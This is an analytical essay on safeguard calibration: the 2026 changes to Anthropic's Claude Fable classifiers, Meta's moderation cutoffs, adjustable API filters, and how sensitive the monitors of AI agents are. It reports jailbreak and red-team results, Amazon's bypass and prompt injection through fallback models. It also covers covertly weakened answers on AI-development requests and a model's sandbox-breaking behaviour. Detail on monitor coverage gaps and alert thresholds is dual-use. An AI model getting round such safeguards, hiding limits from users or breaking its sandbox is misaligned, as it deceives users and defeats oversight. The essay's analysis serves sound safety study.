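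OpenAI avoids this in its High threshold for biology by comparing the model with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. With that baseline, the tenth developer in the example above would have to report an uplift of 40 points. Google DeepMind's comparison with a world without generative AI has a similar effect. Anthropic uses textbooks and simple web searches as the baseline in its expert ratings for biology, so its moving baseline applies mainly to its grading of cyber jailbreaks.

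A defender of the moving baseline can reply that it helps a company decide which jailbreaks to fix first. If fifty have been reported, learning that all fifty beat the tools of 2021 helps very little, and treating today's Log4Shell jailbreak as an emergency wouldn't make anyone safer. The moving baseline is the right one for deciding whether a particular block still does any good. Deciding whether to release a more capable model also requires the total measured from a fixed baseline, and developers could report both.

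This reply is more convincing for software than for biology. Log4Shell became less dangerous largely because people patched it and built scanners for it. The tools that raised the baseline also helped defenders, though a newly found flaw remains dangerous until somebody fixes it. Nobody can patch the human body in the same way. If five models can help a science graduate make a known pathogen, a sixth adds little uplift, but the public is in more danger than when none could.

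## Claude Fable's safeguards from June to November 2026

Anthropic changed the safeguards on Claude Fable several times in the five months after its release and publicly explained most of the changes. Outsiders can therefore see how one company adjusted its caution settings while users pushed for fewer blocks and the US government pushed for more.

| Date in 2026 | Change | What moved | Who pressed for it |
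|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 launches with unusually strict classifiers | Starting point | Anthropic |
| June 10–11 | Hidden limits on AI-development requests become visible | What happens after a flag | Researchers and developers |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns with a new cyber classifier | Classifier, stricter in practice | US government, after a report from Amazon |
| August 7 | Biology fallbacks fall by about 85% | Classifier and its written rules | Users with health and biology questions |
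| September 1 | Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in source code | Scope and classifier | Customers |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests than 5.1 | Probably the classifier | Probably customers |

### How Fable blocks a request

Anthropic offers Fable to the public with strict classifiers and gives Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions, to selected organisations. Fable's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI models, and distillation (using a model's answers to train another model).

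For cybersecurity, Anthropic uses the two-stage design that Cunningham and colleagues described, in which a probe screens all traffic and a second classifier judges what the probe flags. To train its cyber classifiers, Anthropic collected examples of harmful exchanges, rewrote some to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, and added attacks generated by automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

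In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request goes to a weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Companies that build their own products on Fable get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback.

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's argument at launch that an answer from Opus is far better for the user than a refusal. Falling back to Opus makes each false positive less annoying, so the cutoff can be lower. If a fallback is only a fifth as annoying as a refusal, a system that should refuse at a 1% probability of harm should fall back at about 0.2%. The argument is weaker for a company whose program stops when Fable refuses.

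### Four categories of cyber use

After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published the four categories it trains its cyber classifiers to tell apart. "Dual use" means both attackers and defenders need the skill.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-ins), writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
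| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, responding to a break-in | Allow |

The categories are hard to separate. Debugging malware is prohibited, but reverse engineering it (taking it apart to see how it works) is benign. A criminal fixing a virus and an analyst studying one might paste in the same code and ask why the same line fails.

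Anthropic handles such doubts by giving Fable 5 a larger safety margin, which covers much of the low-risk category and some benign requests. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only tasks that Anthropic considers fairly harmless and would need a better jailbreak to reach the dangerous ones.

### The launch on June 9

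Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months before the launch, Anthropic had considered this class of model too disruptive for more than a handful of organisations to use. In the month before release, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on cyber safeguards, but it still launched before the classifiers were precise. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that it had tuned them conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". The classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

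Individual users' experiences differed widely from the average. Anthropic had intentionally blocked almost all biology questions, so a biology student might lose access to Fable in nearly every session, while a novelist might never lose it. The AI commentator Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad. Even Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

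Anthropic argued that making the biology classifier precise first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. People who never asked about biology or hacking got a better model sooner, and the rest still had Opus. This is a good argument, but the strict settings also let Anthropic sell the model early, and a delay would have been expensive. The company had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the launch, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

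The launch documents contain a lot of evidence about harmful requests that the safeguards missed. Anthropic expected determined attackers, partly because cyberattacks can be profitable, and built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual refusals. This attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its ordinary safeguards. On ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, Fable's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns.

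Human attackers had more success. The UK's AI Security Institute took a few hours to develop a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about hacking. With about two more days, it sometimes got Fable to carry out several malicious steps in a row, but by launch it had not reliably gotten Fable to complete long tasks. In a public contest to attack Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, about 100,000 attempts produced two narrow jailbreaks and no universal one, but contestants could not rewind the conversation after a block. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand only "several days of continuous attack" by top experts, a modest standard for a model that state hackers would like to use.

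### The hidden limits on AI development

The original system card also described a safeguard that users could not see. When someone asked for help building frontier language models, such as with training infrastructure, Fable would still answer, but interventions would limit its effectiveness. Willison (2026) reproduced the passage on his blog the next day. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, a figure that doesn't separate correct triggers from mistaken ones.

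Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. Most of the critics Goldman quotes were angry about the secrecy, the self-interest or both. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a cutting-edge model in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research.

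Howard's objection is the hardest to answer. The limits hampered careful competitors as well as reckless ones, and outsiders could not tell which effect Anthropic cared about more. Interconnects accepted that Anthropic was entitled to run its visible cyber and biology filters, however frustrating, but said the damage came from the hidden one.

Hidden limits also make false positives harder to find. A researcher who gets a deliberately weakened answer will probably blame the model or the prompt, so the developer never receives the complaint. But secrecy has a security benefit, because attackers who can't see a block don't know which wording to change.

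Anthropic relented within about a day. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune, adding that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. By June 11, users could see when a flagged request fell back to Opus. The revised system card gave the same examples of restricted work as before, so the published scope had not narrowed. Making the blocks visible may explain the extra false positives, because if attackers can see each block and rephrase, the classifier has to cover more of the harmless requests near the boundary.

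### Amazon's report and the export controls

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave weaker models the same tasks. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the demonstration code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's small models.

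Anthropic concluded that the researchers had reached only behaviour within the safety margin. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in calling it minor, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test on Haiku. The government's caution is also understandable, because it had only a few days' experience with a model that Anthropic had until recently kept from the public, and a technique that unlocks harmless behaviour may be a first step towards unlocking harmful behaviour.

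Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier to block the reported behaviour. The controls ended on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. News coverage, including *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), reported that the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure applies to one known technique, which attackers now have good reason to change, so it is weak evidence of the overall miss rate.

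Anthropic gave no figure for false positives, but it acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic lists debugging as a benign use, so its effort to close a gap in the low-risk category blocked more work that it never meant to restrict. According to Anthropic, testers at the US Commerce Department's AI centre considered both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If the old ones were already that strong, the additional blocks gave the public little extra protection.

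Some users thought the model had become less capable. The software blogger paddo (2026) recalls in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that an outside benchmarking group took a day to find that the model had not changed and the classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

### The biology update of August 7

At launch, Fable 5's biology classifier blocked questions about symptoms and lab results as well as pathogens. Anthropic had never considered lab results dangerous, but a precise classifier is hard to build because legitimate research can look alarming. For example, to make captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of a snake venom that makes blood pressure drop sharply.

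The update rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, cutting biology fallbacks by about 85%. Patients, students and doctors benefited most. Professional biology research still triggered a fallback, now to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic therefore seems to have kept its definition of dangerous biology but narrowed the safety margin around it.

The announcement is much less exact about how many harmful requests the classifier misses. A classifier that will "generally trigger" could miss 10 or 100 out of 1,000. Anthropic believes Fable 5 could give a malicious actor biological capabilities available nowhere else, so that difference matters more than the exact drop in fallbacks.

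### Fable 5.1 and vulnerabilities in source code

By September, the safeguards had become a commercial problem. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, said that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of interruptions from the safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) listed safeguards, price and data retention as subjects of customer feedback that the company was addressing. Anthropic had told Axios in June that it was starting conservatively and would improve the safeguards over time.

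The clearest change was to the scope of the safeguards, which now let Fable 5.1 search source code, the human-readable form of a program, for vulnerabilities. They still block searches of compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship software. Anthropic reasons that defenders normally have their own source code, while attackers often have only the binary. The new rule is easier to apply than the old one, which depended on whether other models could find the same vulnerability. It is also crude, because much software is open source and attackers can read it too.

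Anthropic's tests give some support for letting Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities while blocking it from building attacks. In one test, the models searched for new flaws in open-source programs and tried to turn them into attacks. Mythos 5.1 found at least a crash in 78.7% of trials, about the same as the 79.4% for Opus 5, which was already free to search source code for vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.1 was much better at building attacks, reaching the top score on 17 targets compared with 4 for Opus 5, and Fable 5.1 still blocks that work. Letting Fable search source code therefore adds little to what attackers could already get from Anthropic, though this comparison supports the policy only if it was safe to release Opus 5 with that freedom.

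Anthropic also retrained the classifier to trigger less often on defensive work. MacRumors (2026) reported that Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives. Some of that drop may come from the new scope, because the old classifier's blocks on source-code searches now count as false positives. Fable 5.1's safeguards still triggered more often than Opus 5's because Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for the stronger model.

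News reports of the launch also mentioned 85% fewer interventions on biology questions. This was probably the August improvement rather than a new one, since Anthropic's system card describes Fable 5.1's biological safeguards as the same as Fable 5's.

The published evidence on misses is better for Fable 5.1 than for the July and August changes. The classifiers got the highest possible score on Anthropic's test of harmful cyber requests. When Anthropic reran Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 against the automated attacker on the same revised tasks, the two models were about equally robust. Gray Swan, a security company, used its own automated attacker to seek answers to 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful information on two.

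To measure how well the classifiers handle searches for vulnerabilities, Anthropic sampled real traffic that its monitoring probes had picked out. If those probes resemble the ones in the classifier, requests that get past the classifier are likely to be missing from the test too.

### What the fallback costs

The system sometimes sends harmless work to the weaker model. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult computing tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributed the gap to interventions by its cyber safeguards, and paddo observes that none of the tasks involved cybersecurity. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the true gap could be between zero and about 10 points. Fable 5.1 was tested with an earlier, less precise version of the safeguards, so the gap may be smaller for the released model.

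Fallback can also create a security problem. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file so that a model working for someone else will obey them. In one test that paddo describes, the safeguards sent 64% of requests to a fallback model. Every successful attack came through that model, and none succeeded in the 2,826 responses from Fable 5.1 itself.

The classifier may have sent the fallback model the harder cases, which would make it look worse in this comparison. But Anthropic also found that Fable 5.1 with fallbacks behaved slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the weaker models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. A stricter cutoff reduces the chance that a criminal gets Fable's help with hacking, but it may increase the chance that a criminal hijacks an innocent user's agent, because more of that agent's work goes to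 a model that is easier to fool.

### Fable 5.2 and the claim of equal robustness

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If nearly all blocks were in these two groups, cyber made up roughly three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks, since 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%.

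Anthropic describes the new safeguards as equally robust. If they are, a better classifier is the most likely explanation for the fall, because a looser cutoff would normally let more attacks through. Fable 5.2 also kept the main restrictions, which block penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research. But robustness usually means resistance to deliberate attempts to get round a safeguard. A classifier can be just as hard to jailbreak as before and still miss more of the plainly worded requests near the boundary, so a full comparison needs to measure both jailbreak resistance and missed requests.

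Small losses in robustness can also add up over several releases. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 comparable to Fable 5, and then Fable 5.2 as robust as Fable 5.1. Many tests would miss a 20% increase in the success rate of attacks, but two such increases would make attacks 44% more likely to succeed than in June. Running the same attacks on the first and latest versions would show whether robustness has declined.

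Meanwhile, each miss may do more harm because the model has improved. An engineer at Mozilla told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in finding Firefox vulnerabilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, saw a modest improvement in biology and agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the company's higher danger threshold. Under the cost rule, the cutoff should be stricter when a miss does more harm. A better classifier can offset the added harm, but if the safeguards are only as robust as before, a stronger model carries somewhat more risk.

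### Different settings for different people

A penetration tester and a burglar may send the same request, and no classifier can then tell them apart by the text alone, however well Anthropic trains it. Verified-access programmes check who the user is and apply looser safeguards to the same model for verified users.

Suppose that 1 in 50 members of the public who ask for a working exploit are criminals, compared with 1 in 10,000 vetted professionals. If helping a criminal is 1,000 times as bad as wrongly blocking a legitimate user, the system should block requests that have more than about a 0.1% chance of coming from a criminal. It should then refuse the member of the public (2%) and help the professional (0.01%). The cutoffs for the two groups can be equally cautious even though professionals see far fewer blocks.

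In June, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of critical software. It directed other security professionals to Opus 4.8 through its Cyber Verification Program. The Decoder reported that Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version of Fable with the biology safeguards removed but the cyber safeguards kept. A vaccine researcher has no obvious need to write exploits, and keeping the cyber safeguards limits the damage if the vetting fails.

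By September, a Life Sciences Verification Program had enrolled its first participants, in partnership with the US government. Direct access to Mythos 5.1 was limited to companies and individuals in the United States. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited organisations to apply for Mythos through expanded versions of both programmes.

Anthropic also gives customers indirect access to Mythos through Claude Security, a product that uses Mythos to scan a company's code and suggest fixes. Any customer on the Claude Enterprise plan can use it without joining a verification programme, because the product restricts what they can do with Mythos.

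Verified access disadvantages people who do legitimate work but can't easily prove it, such as independent researchers or students. Joining a programme may not be enough either. One person who claimed to be in the cyber programme complained on the forum Hacker News that Fable was still unusable for writing rules to detect attacks. Another commenter, whom paddo also cites, said that Anthropic lifts the safeguards for a whole organisation at once. If so, the looser cutoff for a vetted company also applies to a dishonest employee or anyone who steals an employee's password.

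## Content filters on social platforms and in developers' tools

When a classifier flags a request to a chatbot, the developer can refuse it or send it to a weaker model. A social platform has more options. It can delete a suspicious post, show it to fewer people, send it to a human reviewer or leave it alone.

### Several cutoffs on one score

A platform can set a different cutoff on the same score for each of these actions. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, explained in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021) that it removes a post automatically only when it is confident that the post breaks the rules. If it is less sure, it may reduce the post's distribution (demotion) or flag the post for review.

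If a filter scores posts from 0 to 1, a platform might delete those above 0.95, demote those above 0.8, send those above 0.6 to a reviewer and leave the rest. Wrongly deleting a post harms its author more than wrongly demoting it, so deletion should require more confidence. Rosen gives the example of people who describe or condemn hate speech they have experienced. Their posts resemble hate speech, so a low cutoff for deletion would silence them. Review does the author little harm, but reviewers' time is limited, so the cutoff for review depends partly on how many reviewers the platform employs.

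Each more severe action needs a higher cutoff. If an engineer lowered the deletion cutoff to 0.75 and left demotion at 0.8, the platform would never demote anything, because it would already have deleted every post that qualified. The effect of loosening the deletion cutoff also depends on the lower tiers. If the platform raises that cutoff to 0.98, a post scoring 0.96 is still demoted, so it reaches fewer people. But if the platform also abolishes demotion, the post can spread freely until a reviewer gets to it.

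Meta has gradually reduced human review of the clearest cases. *How We Review Content* (2020) describes the company's move to rely more on automatic removal where a violation was extremely likely, so that reviewers could concentrate on more important cases. By 2025, Meta was also using language models to remove some posts from the review queue when it was highly confident that they were harmless. This saves time, but it makes wrongly removed and wrongly cleared posts harder to find, because no reviewer sees them unless somebody appeals or complains.

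### Emergency settings around the 2020 election

Facebook temporarily tightened some settings around the November 2020 US presidential election. While officials were counting votes, it demoted posts that its systems predicted might be misinformation, including debunked claims about voting. It also limited the distribution of live videos about the election. Demoting posts let Facebook act on weaker suspicion without deleting more of them. It later relaxed many of its emergency measures, then restored some after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

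Someone has to decide when an emergency begins and ends. A former member of Meta's content policy team recalled in Tech Policy Press that people inside and outside the company used the pandemic, the unrest after George Floyd's death and the 2020 election to push for more restrictions.

Acting late causes harm too. Meta designated the UK a high-risk location on August 6, 2024, during that summer's riots. By then, users had posted three calls for violence against immigrants and Muslims that Meta wrongly left up, according to the Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*. Meta created the Board to review its moderation decisions.

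### Meta's change of January 2025

On January 7, 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a much less cautious approach to moderation, saying there were "just too many mistakes and too much censorship". Tech Policy Press listed the changes, which affected both scope and strictness. Meta removed some restrictions on what people could say about subjects such as immigration and gender. Its automated filters would look only for illegal and high-severity violations, and Meta would wait for a user report before acting on lesser ones. It would also require more confidence before removing content. Meta said it would stop most demotions of suspected violations, which removed much of the tier of enforcement below deletion.

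An insulting post might therefore stay up because the rules now allowed it, because nobody had reported it, or because its score fell below the new cutoff. Relying on reports works worst where everyone who sees a post agrees with it, as in a closed group.

Meta had evidence that its old settings were too strict. It was removing millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024, and its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes, leaving aside large spam attacks.

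The change also had a political explanation. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* noted that Donald Trump had written before the 2024 election that Zuckerberg would go to prison for life if he did anything illegal. The former policy employee accepted that politics played a part but pointed out that Zuckerberg had praised free expression in a 2019 speech. An error rate of 10 to 20% was a good reason to change something, whatever the motive.

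Meta's stated reason for the changes justified the new approach to enforcement better than the new rules. The digital rights group EFF considered enforcement and rules separately, and criticised Meta for loosening its rules selectively, particularly to allow more anti-LGBTQ+ speech. In April 2025 the Oversight Board said that Meta had announced the changes "hastily" and had published nothing about any prior human rights assessment. Among its 17 recommendations and related comments, the Board called on Meta to check whether reducing automated detection would do more harm in countries at war or in crisis.

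### Fewer mistakes and fewer removals

Meta reported that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. It had switched off some error-prone systems, given other classifiers more information, raised cutoffs and sometimes required more than one review before removing content. By August the reduction was more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

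The digital rights organisation SMEX objected that the fall came partly from looking for fewer violations. Overall removals did fall in the first quarter, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*.

Meta's later figures support SMEX's objection. Meta began publishing its precision, the share of removals that were correct, in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), which reported more than 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the middle of 2026. The estimate for December 2024 implied 80 to 90%, so precision has probably improved, but by less than a 75% cut in mistakes might suggest.

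Suppose Meta used to remove 1,000 posts, 150 of them by mistake. Cutting mistakes by 75% would leave about 38. If those are 9% of all removals, Meta now removes only about 420 posts, and its correct removals have fallen from 850 to about 380. This calculation is rough, because the 75% figure covers the United States and the precision figure covers the world. The new rules would also allow some of the posts that Meta no longer removes. Still, the calculation shows how a large fall in mistakes can come mostly from removing fewer posts.

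Meta also reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025. People posted hundreds of billions of items, so a rate of 0.1% would mean hundreds of millions of wrongful removals.

### Violence and bullying after the change

To track how much harmful content it misses, which precision doesn't measure, Meta has reviewers label samples and estimates prevalence, the share of content views that go to rule-breaking posts. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook has roughly tripled since late 2024.

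| Quarter | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | Last quarter before the new approach |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More such content shared, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

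Meta attributed a further rise in the second quarter of 2025 to its efforts to reduce mistakes, and responded by improving its enforcement guidance. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes the later adjustment to detection, which was followed by a fall of about a fifth. Together, these admissions are good evidence that the looser settings let more violent content through.

The prevalence figures don't show how much of the tripling the settings caused. New labelling can raise measured prevalence even if people see the same posts, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) gave that explanation for an earlier increase. In March 2026 Meta said it would start using AI to help measure prevalence, which may have changed the figures again. Relabelling a sample from 2024 with the current method would show how much of the rise is real.

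The prevalence of bullying on Facebook rose much less at first, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025. Meta attributed the increase to a spike in March. The new level was still slightly below the 0.08–0.09% that Bickert (2022) had presented as progress in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2022*. Bullying rose again in the third quarter, by which time Meta had changed its labelling.

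The bullying figure also leaves out a lot. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, it covers only bullying that a reviewer can recognise without a deeper understanding of the context. A cruel joke that only the victim's classmates understand doesn't count, and an automated filter is unlikely to catch it either.

Prevalence can also mislead when the rules change, because Meta's figures count only posts that break its current rules. If Meta allows a kind of insult that it used to ban, people may see more abuse while the official figure stays the same or falls. *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025.

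### Meta's new AI reviewers

In 2026 Meta began replacing much of its older enforcement system with more advanced AI, but said its rules would stay the same. Its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports an early test on adult sexual solicitation in which AI caught more than twice as much violating content as human teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. If the test was fair, the AI detects violations better than those teams.

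Meta says that, on average, its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. Systems that do well on average can still perform poorly in particular languages. In *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports complaints from Meta employees that the AI often misses nuance, especially outside English, and takes down posts it should leave up. The employees also said that users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected.

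Meta has a financial reason to automate moderation quickly. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, reports that language models have replaced about half of human review requests and that the change should save billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost is the motive. If Meta published both error rates by language, outsiders could better judge whether the replacement has gone too far.

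Less enforcement doesn't prevent conspicuous mistakes with political speech. In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) criticised Meta for removing the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, shortly before the midterm elections, and for wrongly restricting the advertising accounts of Brazil's president during an election. The Board complained that Meta publishes counts of its activity, such as accounts removed, but no measures of how well its election enforcement works.

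### Filters that customers set

Companies that sell access to AI models now leave some decisions about how strict filters should be to their customers. A developer building a children's homework app may want to block mild insults that would be normal in a video game. Google, Microsoft and Amazon therefore offer adjustable filters, usually with a separate setting for each type of content.

| Service | Levels offered | Default | What the customer can't switch off |
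|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini API | Low, medium or high and above; block none; off | Off | Protection against severe harms, such as child exploitation |
| Microsoft's Azure | Low, medium or high severity and above; no filter if approved | Medium and above | The main filters, without approval |
| Amazon's Bedrock | None, low, medium or high strength | No guardrail until the customer adds one | Amazon's own abuse detection |

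The labels are easy to misread. Azure's "high" setting is the loosest short of no filter because it blocks only the most severe content, while in Bedrock "high" refers to the filter's strength and is the strictest setting.

In the Gemini API, the interface through which other software uses Google's models, "high" has referred to the probability that content is harmful, not to its severity. A mild insult can be almost certain to count as harassment, while an ambiguous death threat is less certain to be harmful but far more serious. The threat deserves a lower cutoff because missing it could do more harm. Google's *Safety and content filters*, for its business platform, describes a method that also takes severity into account. That method is now the default there, but models older than Gemini 1.5 used probability alone, so a customer who changed models could get different results at the same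 level.

Google's default content filtering has become much looser. Its older PaLM interface by default blocked content with a medium or high probability of harm across six categories, and Gemini's documentation once listed the same default threshold. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the adjustable filters are now off by default because of "the model's inherent safety". Google still applies fixed protections, which also cover cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, according to its *Understand and configure safety settings*.

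Turning the filters off may be sensible if the model already refuses harmful requests, because the filters add false positives of their own. To show that it is sensible, Google would need to report how much harmful content gets through with and without the filters.

Microsoft first gave customers more control over Azure OpenAI's content filters, then tightened one default. In June 2023, a customer complained in *Regarding opting out of Azure OpenAI content filtering* (9 Spl, 2023) that the filter was blocking ordinary survey responses. A Microsoft employee replied that the customer would have to submit a form and get approval to opt out or set the filter's levels. According to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, all customers could later adjust the levels, but they still needed approval to turn the filters off. Only "managed" customers could apply, and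 Microsoft wasn't accepting new managed customers.

Microsoft made Azure's default setting for jailbreak detection more cautious. In late 2024, detection was off unless the customer turned it on. By February 2025 it was on by default, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, though customers could still switch it off.

Amazon Bedrock customers who want its content filters have to create a "guardrail" and choose a filter strength for categories such as hate, violence and attempts to manipulate the model. Without a guardrail, the models still refuse whatever their developers trained them to refuse.

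Evidence of another tightening, in Google's consumer Gemini app, is much weaker. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) collected complaints that an update in late August 2026 had made the app refuse harmless fiction and even a question about formatting a document. The app's store rating reportedly fell from 4.66 to 3.86. Google's release notes mentioned only improvements from its models. Something probably changed for some users, but the complaints can't show whether Google moved a cutoff, retrained a classifier or released a model that refused more often.

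### How much choice a default leaves

Many people never change a default, even when the decision matters to them, which weakens the usual argument that adjustable filters respect customers' choices. *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (Johnson and Goldstein, 2003) reports an online experiment in which people were asked whether they would donate their organs. Only 42% agreed when they had to opt in, compared with 82% when they had to opt out. When there was no default and everyone had to choose, 79% agreed. The opt-in default therefore led to far less agreement than a required choice did, even though people were free to change the answer.

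Software developers have stronger reasons to look at their settings than people answering a hypothetical survey do, but they are more likely to correct a default that is too strict than one that is too loose. A filter that is too strict breaks the product, so the developer gets complaints and looks for the setting, as the Azure customer did. A filter that is too loose causes no error message. The developer may not find out until somebody has been harassed, and the victim may never complain to the developer.

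Google has also advised developers to adjust the filters only if their application consistently requires it. It gave this advice both when the filters blocked medium-probability harm by default and when they were off by default. A developer who followed it would have had a filter under the old default and none under the new one, without choosing either.

Google and Microsoft could test the claim by publishing how many customers change each setting, and in which direction. They could also remove the default and make every new customer choose a level. That would better respect developers' choices, but app users would still have to accept the level the developer picked.

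## How sensitive the monitoring of AI agents is

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Its developer can have another AI system read the transcript, a record of what the agent did, and raise an alert if something looks wrong. Transcripts often include the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. How much this monitoring catches depends on the cutoff for an alert and on other settings.

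### The parts of monitoring sensitivity

Coverage is the share of activity that the monitor reads. A developer with an excellent monitor on 90% of its agents' work will still miss everything in the other 10%, which may be the riskiest part.

The strength of the monitor also matters, including how much it can see. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for an agent that works alone for hours or days. The monitor judges the whole session, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something the user would never have approved.

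The remaining two parts are the delay before anyone reviews the activity and the response an alert triggers. An alert may go into a log, notify someone, pause the agent or block the action. More disruptive responses need a higher cutoff, just as deleting a post on a social platform needs a higher cutoff than demoting it.

These settings can vary within one product. OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* describes different treatment depending on how a customer's program connects to the model.

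| Connection | Does this system monitor it? | Can it stop the agent automatically? |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API, with a feature that links successive requests | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API, without such a feature | Yes | No, but the customer can receive alerts |
| Chat Completions API | No, though other safety checks apply | No |

Two companies could therefore give the same model the same job and get different protection. Even in the first row, the monitor runs alongside the agent and does not approve each action in advance, so an agent may delete a file before the monitor flags the deletion, and stopping the agent would not restore the file.

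### How reviewers' time sets the cutoff

Suppose a company's agents produce a million transcripts a day, 20 of which show something seriously wrong, and its staff can review 500. A monitor with a 1% false alarm rate produces about 10,000 false alarms. To reduce that to roughly 500, the company has to raise the cutoff for flagging a transcript until the false alarm rate is near 0.05%. If the detection rate falls from 95% to 60% as a result, the monitor flags 12 of the 20 bad transcripts instead of 19.

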